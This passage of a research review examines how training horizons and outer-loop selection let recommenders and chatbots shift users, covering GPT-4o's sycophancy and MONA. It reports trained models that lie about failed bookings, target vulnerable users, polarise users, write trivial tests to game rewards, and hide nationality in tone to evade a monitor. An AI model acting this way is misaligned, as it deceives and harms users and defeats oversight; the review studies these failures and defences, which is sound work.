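Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy for both mechanisms. It trains $N$ agents in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every agent to the next copy after each step, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. If $N$ is larger than the selection interval, no agent revisits a copy before the outer loop compares the agents, so cooperating helps an agent's competitors and lowers its own rank.

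Context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The exception was a population of only 10 agents with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A company that compares chatbots usually does the opposite of this. It assigns each user to one version for the whole test, so a version that wins users over also collects their later ratings. Take two versions, one that flatters ordinary users and one that always answers plainly:

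| How users meet the versions over ten turns | Flattering version, average rating | Plain version, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| One version throughout | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| The versions alternate | 1.32 | 1.45 |

The second row averages over users who start with either version. Alternation reverses the result because the plain version now receives half of the generous ratings that flattery produced, without the drawbacks of flattering users. The users in the test are still flattered, but the company no longer chooses the flattering version. The company also can't credit a return visit to one version if the user has seen both, which it may want to do.

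### A simulated news recommender

To see whether the effect appears outside such small tests, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article that user will click and puts one article at the top. Seeing an article on a topic always increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users also become more loyal the more the top article interests them, and loyal types arrive more often.

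Every 10 steps, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders and replaced the less accurate ones with copies of the more accurate ones, without changing any hyperparameters. Over 20 trials, this selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made their interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

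Higher accuracy alone might make a recommender cause more drift, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those under selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This would be worrying for more capable systems, though the evidence is one simulation with a very small network.

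The researchers designed the simulated users so that they would change regardless of which recommender they met. The experiment isolates the extra change due to selection. The result held for other settings as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping slowed learning here when there was no outer loop and did not noticeably reduce the drift when there was one. The researchers think the method is unsuitable because each copy of the service ends up with different users, so the best predictions for one copy may be wrong for the next. Real people also differ from one another, so rotating users among chatbots would probably not work as well as context swapping did in the prisoner's dilemma.

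### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Few companies are known to run population-based training on chatbots, but all chatbot developers choose between versions of a model. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and release one of them. They also try different learning rates, reward weights and data mixtures. These choices lengthen the training horizon only if the score used to make them measures effects over a longer period. For example, a flattering checkpoint could lose to a plain one in a test of single replies to ordinary users but win in a test of ten-turn conversations, even if the training of both was completely myopic.

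The closest published parallel is *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In reinforcement learning, Meta's developers gave the model a fixed piece of conversation and trained only the final reply, with rewards mainly from a model of trained annotators' preferences. But their stated goal was user engagement, which they measured in seven-day tests, usually with 10% of traffic each on the new and current versions. *Breadth* measured how many periods of the test a user was active in, and *depth* measured the total engagement of users who were active at all.

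Seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 improved on both measures. The version with the largest gain in breadth raised it by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The developers also used such tests to decide how to train. Replacing one training loss with GRPO raised breadth by 1.52%, and drawing prompts from conversations with the latest model rather than older ones raised depth by 10.6%. By choosing training recipes this way, the developers reward them for what users do days later, which no single update in the inner loop can do.

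Each cycle starts again from Meta's Llama 3.1, so data carries over from one version to the next but parameters do not, unlike in population-based training. Users' conversations with the released version supply the next set of prompts, and the best replies from several candidate models become training examples. If one version made users more receptive to flattery, its successor would train on conversations with those users.

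As with the return visits at Kuaishou, the percentages don't show whether the engagement came from better service or from a lasting change in users. Over the same period the chatbots became much better at following their instructions, and adding pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% by itself.

### Return visits and GPT-4o

GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, provides better evidence about what such a test can select. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers made many candidate updates, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users.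 According to four employees, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it each day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Many users complained of absurd flattery, and within days the company went back to the previous version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that even that version was too sycophantic.

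OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supports the main points of the employees' account. It lists thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the measures in its user tests, and says the company overrode its testers' doubts because users who tried the model liked it. It doesn't specifically mention return visits, so the evidence for how much they mattered in the decision comes from the employees.

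The flattery probably came from the training update rather than from selection. OpenAI reports that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings of single replies can teach this kind of immediate sycophancy without any credit for later turns. The outer loop then failed to remove the flattery and, according to the employees, favoured it. The case therefore shows that a company chose a sycophantic model partly because people came back to it, but not that HH had learned to make people come back or that its users' preferences had changed.

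The loop also continued past this release. In a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote a person who worked on the model and called the effect of user signals on daily active users a "'wow' bump". These signals included users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Schechner and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on the signals when they trained later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Engagement thus influenced which reward the next model received, even if that reward was based on only one reply.

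In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day at that time.

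### How strong the outer loop is

Human selection of this kind is much weaker than the outer loops in the experiments. Choosing one of eight candidates provides at most three bits of information, and a company may do it only every month or two. The company can select only traits that some candidate already has. In population-based training with 1,000 agents, selection happens repeatedly throughout the run, and the agents' initial rates of cooperation vary widely. No published experiment shows how many candidates and rounds are needed before selection by retention outweighs myopic training in a large language model.

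Automation is increasing both numbers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube in which language-model agents propose changes to the video recommender, write the code and run the tests. They state the aim as two nested problems. Training finds the weights $\theta^*(\Phi)$ that best fit the proxy objective under a configuration $\Phi$, and the outer loop looks for

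$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi\ \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))$$

subject to limits on cost. Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of live measures meant to reflect users' long-term satisfaction, which take days or weeks to observe. The configuration includes the optimiser, the network's structure and the definition of the reward itself.

One agent scores proposals on logged data every few minutes. Another runs once a day, decides which candidates to try on real users and records the results for both agents to read. The team could run around 100 experiments a week with this system, compared with at most about ten by hand. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

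In one case the agents adjusted four numbers in the reward using live measures alone. Engineers had tried for months to find values that improved results both on the video page and across YouTube. The agents found them in two weeks, with gains of 0.21% on the page and 0.05% across the site. The recommender already learned long-term value from rewards within a session. The outer loop changed those rewards, which extended the period that could shape the recommender's behaviour from a session to days or weeks.

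*RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems and notes a shared limitation: each trial is resource-intensive and noisy, and many fail as a result. YouTube's agents also receive limits on particular metrics, such as a maximum increase of 1%. They could receive a limit on changes in users' preferences too, if someone measured those changes.

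## Evidence that trained systems shape users' later responses

A long training horizon can give a system an incentive to change its users, but the system may never act on it. A system may also change its users when the horizon is short. To show that the horizon matters, a study must train systems at different horizons on the same reward, since otherwise a flaw in the reward could explain what they learn. It must also measure changes in users' later responses, since a high rating for a reply doesn't show that the reply changed anyone. Three of the studies discussed here do both, all with simulated users.

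### One recommender at two discount factors

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender with $\gamma = 0$ and another with $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the reward, network and training algorithm (PPO) the same.

In their simulation, each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose items partly at random, but less so when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and least near 270. A recommender can therefore get the most engagement from users whose preferences are near 270. Users expect future lists of items to resemble the current one, and their preferences drift towards ones that such lists would satisfy.

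The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the ones the user had at the time, the ones the user started with, and the ones the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

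The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. Both trained recommenders shifted them towards 270 degrees instead, and the one with the longer horizon shifted them much more strongly.

Training at $\gamma = 0$ never credited a recommendation with later engagement, so the myopic recommender's effect on users was a by-product of showing them what they would enjoy now. Only the difference between the two columns is due to the horizon. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated sessions, with standard errors below 0.1. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an incentive, but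 it does not show how often real users provide one.

A long horizon didn't always lead to a large shift. The researchers trained another recommender at $\gamma = 0.99$ and added the scores from the second and third rows to its reward. The items it recommended scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences, and its engagement fell to 5.28, below that of the ordinary myopic recommender.

A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 past sessions. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the harm. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's score by users' initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A long-horizon recommender trained entirely on users simulated by this model still learned to shift preferences, and it scored −1.24 when tested on the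 original simulated users.

Two experiments from earlier sections also pass both tests. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, selecting among whole recommenders made users' interests change more. In the Kuaishou simulator, built from real logs, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 shortened users' absences by only 2%. The much larger effect on the circle may be due in large part to how the researchers designed its users.

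### Polarising users to win later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a strategy that looks more deliberate. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. It observes how often the user has clicked on each source but not the user's views. Showing left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The researchers based this effect loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

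The recommender was trained on five types of user by Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.999$, so the last click counted almost as much as the first. With left-wing users, it learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts to identify what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although few users clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to users who were now more likely to click on them. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and the strategy generalized to types of user that were not included in training.

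The centrist user is a partial control, because no recommendation changes that user's click probabilities. The recommender simply served this user's existing tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train a short-horizon version, but their numbers show what it would have gained. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Showing one right-wing post therefore costs 0.3 expected clicks. If it multiplies the 0.4 by a factor $p$ and $n$ recommendations remain, it later gains up to $0.4\,(p-1)\,n$ clicks. Ignoring the small discount and the cap, polarising this user pays when

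$$(p - 1)\,n > 0.75$$

With 15 recommendations left, $p$ only has to exceed 1.05. With one left, it has to exceed 1.75, and at $\gamma = 0$ no value of $p$ is high enough. The incentive in this simulation therefore depends on the horizon, although the experiment didn't vary the horizon.

A simple recommender that chose at random for the first ten steps and then kept to the most successful source earned rewards similar to those of the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies with similar rewards exist, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the simple recommender also polarises users by accident. Its ten random choices include about three posts from the opposing side.

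*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) reports an even stronger effect, but its experiment changed the reward to directly favour shifting users' beliefs. After a million training episodes, the recommender had pushed simulated users' beliefs to about −0.8 or 0.8, near the ends of the scale. This shows that a recommender can learn to polarise users when rewarded for it, but not whether a longer horizon makes it do so.

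### What YouTube's longer horizon shows

A longer horizon can also protect users, as in the clickbait example. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, on why YouTube was interested in longer horizons. One reason was to avoid clickbait, but the paper doesn't report that clickbait fell.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes how to add long-term value estimates to an existing myopic recommender. Its live experiments on YouTube tested whether the method works at that scale. A test of the clickbait claim would also need to compare what the myopic and long-term recommenders showed, and measure whether viewers' trust or tastes changed.

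Such effects are hard to measure. According to a 2022 abstract on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page, return visits are difficult to optimise because they are sparse and their signal is weak relative to the noise. The same problem would affect a comparison of horizons, especially if the difference were as small as in the Kuaishou simulator.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to raise the ratings they received from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. They used four settings:

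| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with users, even on extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |

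The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a different training algorithm gave similar results in early experiments.

#### The horizon in these experiments

The main algorithm was a repeated form of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from replies labelled good or bad rather than from paired comparisons. In each round, a language model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The program averaged the ratings in each conversation, then labelled every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations good and every reply in the bottom sixteenth bad. The algorithm used no critic and no discounting between turns.

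The horizon was therefore one conversation. In the therapy and political settings, a conversation was a single turn, so training was fully myopic, but it still produced harmful replies. In the two-turn settings, the second rating counted as much as the first towards the label of the first reply. For the flattering chatbot, this rule would give a two-turn conversation an average of 1.05 with flattery and 1.00 without it.

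The booking setting has two turns, but the reward for lying about a booking doesn't depend on the second. Users can't see that the booking tool has failed, so they rate the false confirmation highly at once. A longer horizon could discourage the lie if the user later found no reservation at the hotel and the rating reflected that.

The advice setting comes closest to testing influence on later responses. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks the chatbot. Another language model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the program uses that probability to draw the outcome at random. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can lead them to rate the chatbot more highly in the rest of the conversation. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

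Users' later behavior changed measurably, but this doesn't show that the model learned to produce that change because of the second turn. Encouraging replies may also have earned better ratings in the first turn. Training the same model with each rating credited only to its own reply would settle this. Williams and colleagues also say it is unrealistic to assume that harmful actions lead to better ratings.

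They call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think suits deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in preferences or values. By their description, then, their models mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had.

#### Finding the vulnerable users

In the first experiments, every user would reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits, and the others did not. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else.

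A simple calculation explains why the model needs to tell users apart. Let $q$ be the probability, given what the model can see, that a user is gameable. If a harmful reply gains $g$ in rating from a gameable user and loses $l$ with any other user, it pays when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

With no information about the user, $q$ is 0.02, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the profile shows that the user is gameable, any gain is enough.

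In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model learned to target gameable users by their favourite colour when that was the only difference between the profiles. When the opening messages made the two groups hard to distinguish, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the openings were identical, so that it could learn a user's type only by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

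Longer conversations can therefore increase the danger even without a longer reward horizon, because they give the model more information about the user. Memory of earlier conversations could have the same effect.

#### Defences and their side effects

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. They then had GPT-4o-mini check conversations and exclude harmful ones from training. Versions of this filter used a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and another treated the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

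In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this as harmful, although both tactics served to avoid a bad rating for the failure.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A company that used only general tests to compare systems trained at different horizons could therefore miss the behaviour it was looking for.

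The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was quite often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

#### The null result at ten turns

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns in exploratory experiments. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two turns. They concluded that their method didn't optimise well enough over many turns, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as multi-turn methods improve.

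The training rule makes that explanation plausible because it gives all ten replies in a ten-turn conversation the same label, although only one or two may have affected the ratings. But the result doesn't support the idea that longer horizons already made these chatbots more manipulative. If the optimiser can't use a longer horizon, the result leaves open whether using one would make them more manipulative.

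The optimiser is also old. As earlier sections described, developers now train agents on tasks of more than 30 turns and have better ways to credit individual replies. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what agents trained with today's methods would learn from ten turns of user ratings.

*UserRL* comes closer to the missing comparison because it includes a persuasion environment. But its training collapsed under own-turn credit, so there is no working one-turn system to compare with the persuasion learned at longer horizons.

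### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users give a heart reaction to about 0.1% of its replies. The developers trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it. They then used the prediction as a reward for training a larger language model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, they generated four replies and trained the larger model on one selected by reward. Earlier turns could affect the predicted reward, but hearts given in later turns couldn't count towards the current reply.

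The developers tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned this association and, at the higher weight, sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed only gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their replies were more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

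A short horizon favors this form of gaming. At face value, the rates in the training data imply that a farewell raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the farewell ends the conversation, the chatbot also loses a 0.1% chance of a heart on every turn that would have followed. The farewell therefore yields more expected hearts over a single turn, but fewer over the whole conversation if it cuts off two or more turns. A longer horizon would have discouraged the farewells, though it might have encouraged the chatbot to keep people talking.

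The developers considered longer-term effects when choosing the signal. They found that users whose first-day feedback had a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this was a correlation among existing users, and training did not reward return visits.

The live test also doesn't show whether the chatbot changed its users. People may have given more hearts because they liked the warmer replies, or because they gradually became more generous. Comparing each user's reactions to similar replies early and late in the test would help distinguish these explanations.

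OpenAI describes a similar one-turn structure in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its general description of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The description includes no credit for later turns.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the developer's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result, since OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same ratings credited over a longer period.

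In its later account, OpenAI added that users' saved memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, information about the user also helped a model find the people who would reward bad behaviour. Neither this targeting nor the sycophancy needed a long horizon.

The table applies the two tests to each study.

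| Study | Users | Different horizons with the same reward? | Change in later responses measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Simulated | Yes, $\gamma = 0$ and $0.99$ | Yes, in preferences |
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, with and without an outer loop | Yes, in interests |
| Cai and colleagues | Simulated from logs | Yes, $\gamma = 0$ and $0.9$ | Yes, in time until return |
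| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated | No | Yes, in later clicks |
| *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* | Simulated | No, the reward changed | Yes, in beliefs |
| YouTube's longer horizon, as cited by Carroll and colleagues, 2024 | Real | No comparison reported | No |
| Williams and colleagues, one-turn settings | Simulated | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues, advice setting | Simulated | Only in exploratory runs, with no significant increase in harm | Yes, in whether users took the action |
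| Qian and colleagues | Simulated | Attempted, but own-turn training collapsed | Yes, in attitudes in one environment |
| Han and colleagues | Real | No, the weight on the reward changed | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Real | No | No |

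## Ways to keep the horizon short, and what they cost

A developer can make a chatbot myopic across turns by crediting each reply only with its own rating. But this also removes the credit for useful preparation, such as a question that mildly annoys the user but leads to a much better answer. Two proposals are meant to keep some of that foresight without rewarding a system for changing its users. MONA shortens the horizon and relies on an overseer to judge which actions will prove useful. Path-specific objectives leave the horizon long but exclude any later reward that the system gains by changing the user.

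### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The myopic half deletes every reward after the current step, as the first section described. The other half adds an *approval reward*, in which an overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. With $r^I$ for the immediate reward and $r^A$ for the approval, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to choose

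$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big( r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i)) \big)$$

In the flattering chatbot example, the immediate rating is 0.4 higher for a plain answer, so training reinforces flattery only if the overseer's approval is more than 0.4 higher for flattery. An overseer who forecasts the user's remaining ratings in a ten-turn conversation would give flattery 13.5 and a plain answer 9, which restores the incentive to flatter. An overseer who asks whether the reply helps the user has no such reason to prefer flattery.

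The first section gave the theorem on control incentives. Its proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary training, the chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

exists for every later step $j$. Under MONA only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count, and no later state lies on a chain to either. The agent can still gain by making the overseer think too well of the present action.

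Two further proofs show that what a myopic agent learns depends on how the overseer sets the approval. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best long-term policy, the agent learns a policy that is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The second case amounts to one round of the retraining loop that Carroll and colleagues analysed in recommender systems. A developer who kept recomputing the approval from the agent's own results would run the whole loop and bring back the long horizon.

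Farquhar and colleagues also describe an $M$-step version, which counts a few later rewards before the approval takes over. Numbered so that $M = 1$ is MONA itself, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j \;+\; r^A_{i+M-1}\Big]$$

Like the fixed-horizon critics described earlier, it gives no direct weight to rewards beyond its window. But when $M$ is above 1, those rewards still train the agent's next actions, which affect the rewards inside the present window. The researchers expect this indirect influence to be milder than ordinary long-horizon training, though they find its effects hard to predict.

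### The same rewards at different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments and gave both methods the same rewards, so any difference in behaviour comes from the horizon. None of the environments contains a user, so the experiments test whether an agent prepares to cheat at its task but don't measure influence on people.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The program's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

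After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests.

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked why MONA avoids this, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct and a myopic agent might seem to have no reason to write a better one. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, answered that the scoring model probably rewarded thoroughness as well as correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. As in the flattery example, MONA discourages the preparatory step only if that step scores slightly worse at the time. If it scores equally well, training favours neither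 option, and the outcome depends on the model's existing habits.

The second environment concerns hidden communication. The model summarises a loan application, then decides from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predict the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it, because the right answer is to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

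Ordinary training exceeded that limit. The model learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more doubtful tone than it used for Welsh applicants with identical finances, and its later decisions followed the tone. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it. The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in its tone.

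The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole. The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, and the researchers could add random noise to it.

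With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but some horizons were long enough for that and too short for cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be even longer without leading to cheating. Developers can seldom choose a horizon this way, because they would need to know how many steps an undiscovered cheat takes.

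Another agent started with a policy that always cheated. MONA removed the cheating in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the cheat.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee that training finds a profitable strategy either. In a fourth environment, which the team left out of its main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have gained by letting each other win at low prices. Under ordinary training they tried several ways of colluding, such as encoding their price limits in their bids, but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The team suspects that problems with the training setup explain this.

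### When approval depends on the outcome

In the loan task, the researchers tried another seemingly reasonable source of approval. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score of that decision became the summary's approval. The agent in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it soon learned to hide nationality in the tone anyway, because the tone also influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Although each update covered a single step, the approval already included the later reward.

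Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how well they could finish the task themselves after it | Little, but the agent can't learn plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Forecasts how useful it is if the agent continues | The agent may make the action look more useful than it is |
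| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a cheat |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish it in a simulator | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish it for real and uses the reward | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

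They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The frozen decision-maker shows the weakness of the fourth option. The hindsight training of Liang and colleagues also belongs in the lower half of the table, because its evaluators judge after seeing a simulated outcome.

Filan points out that partial foresight can be worse than none. An overseer who doesn't foresee the later reward won't approve an action because of it, and one who sees how the agent would get the reward can object. But an overseer who correctly predicts a good result and misses the bad way it comes about may approve the action. In the flattering chatbot example, this overseer would predict that users will end up delighted without knowing why. Lindner thought one person was unlikely to foresee the result but miss its cause, but agreed that a prediction market could do this.

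### A reproduction with learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the grid environment and compared the final results of training with PPO. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from result files that the original team had released and didn't repeat the full training, so they confirm what the team reported but aren't an independent replication.

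The MONA agent in that comparison received ideal approval, computed from a policy that already behaved well. Heath then replaced this with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a cheat, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

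This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has identified as cheating, even though MONA's main attraction was that nobody would have to recognise the cheat.

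### Checking a training run

To implement MONA for neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step pieces and then apply an ordinary update. The cut shortens the horizon only if training treats every piece as terminated, not truncated. A developer who wants a chatbot to be myopic across turns would have several such settings to check:

| Part of the training run | What keeps credit within one turn |
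|---|---|
| Unit of a step | A clear distinction between tokens and turns, so that $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ have a known meaning |
| Discount factor | 0 between turns and 1 within a reply |
| End of each training sequence | Termination after every turn, with no value estimate added |
| Critic | Training on single-turn returns only; for a fixed horizon of several turns, the time remaining as an input |
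| Credit scheme | Each rating counts only for its own reply |
| Reward source | No session totals, later outcomes or forecasts of later ratings |
| Outer loop | Selection of checkpoints and settings by single-turn results with users they haven't already influenced |

The definition of the effective horizon also suggests a simple test. The tester alters only the ratings after turn $t$ in a recorded batch, recomputes the advantages, and checks whether the advantage of the reply in turn $t$ changes. If a rating from beyond the nominal episode changes it, the effective horizon extends past the end of that episode.

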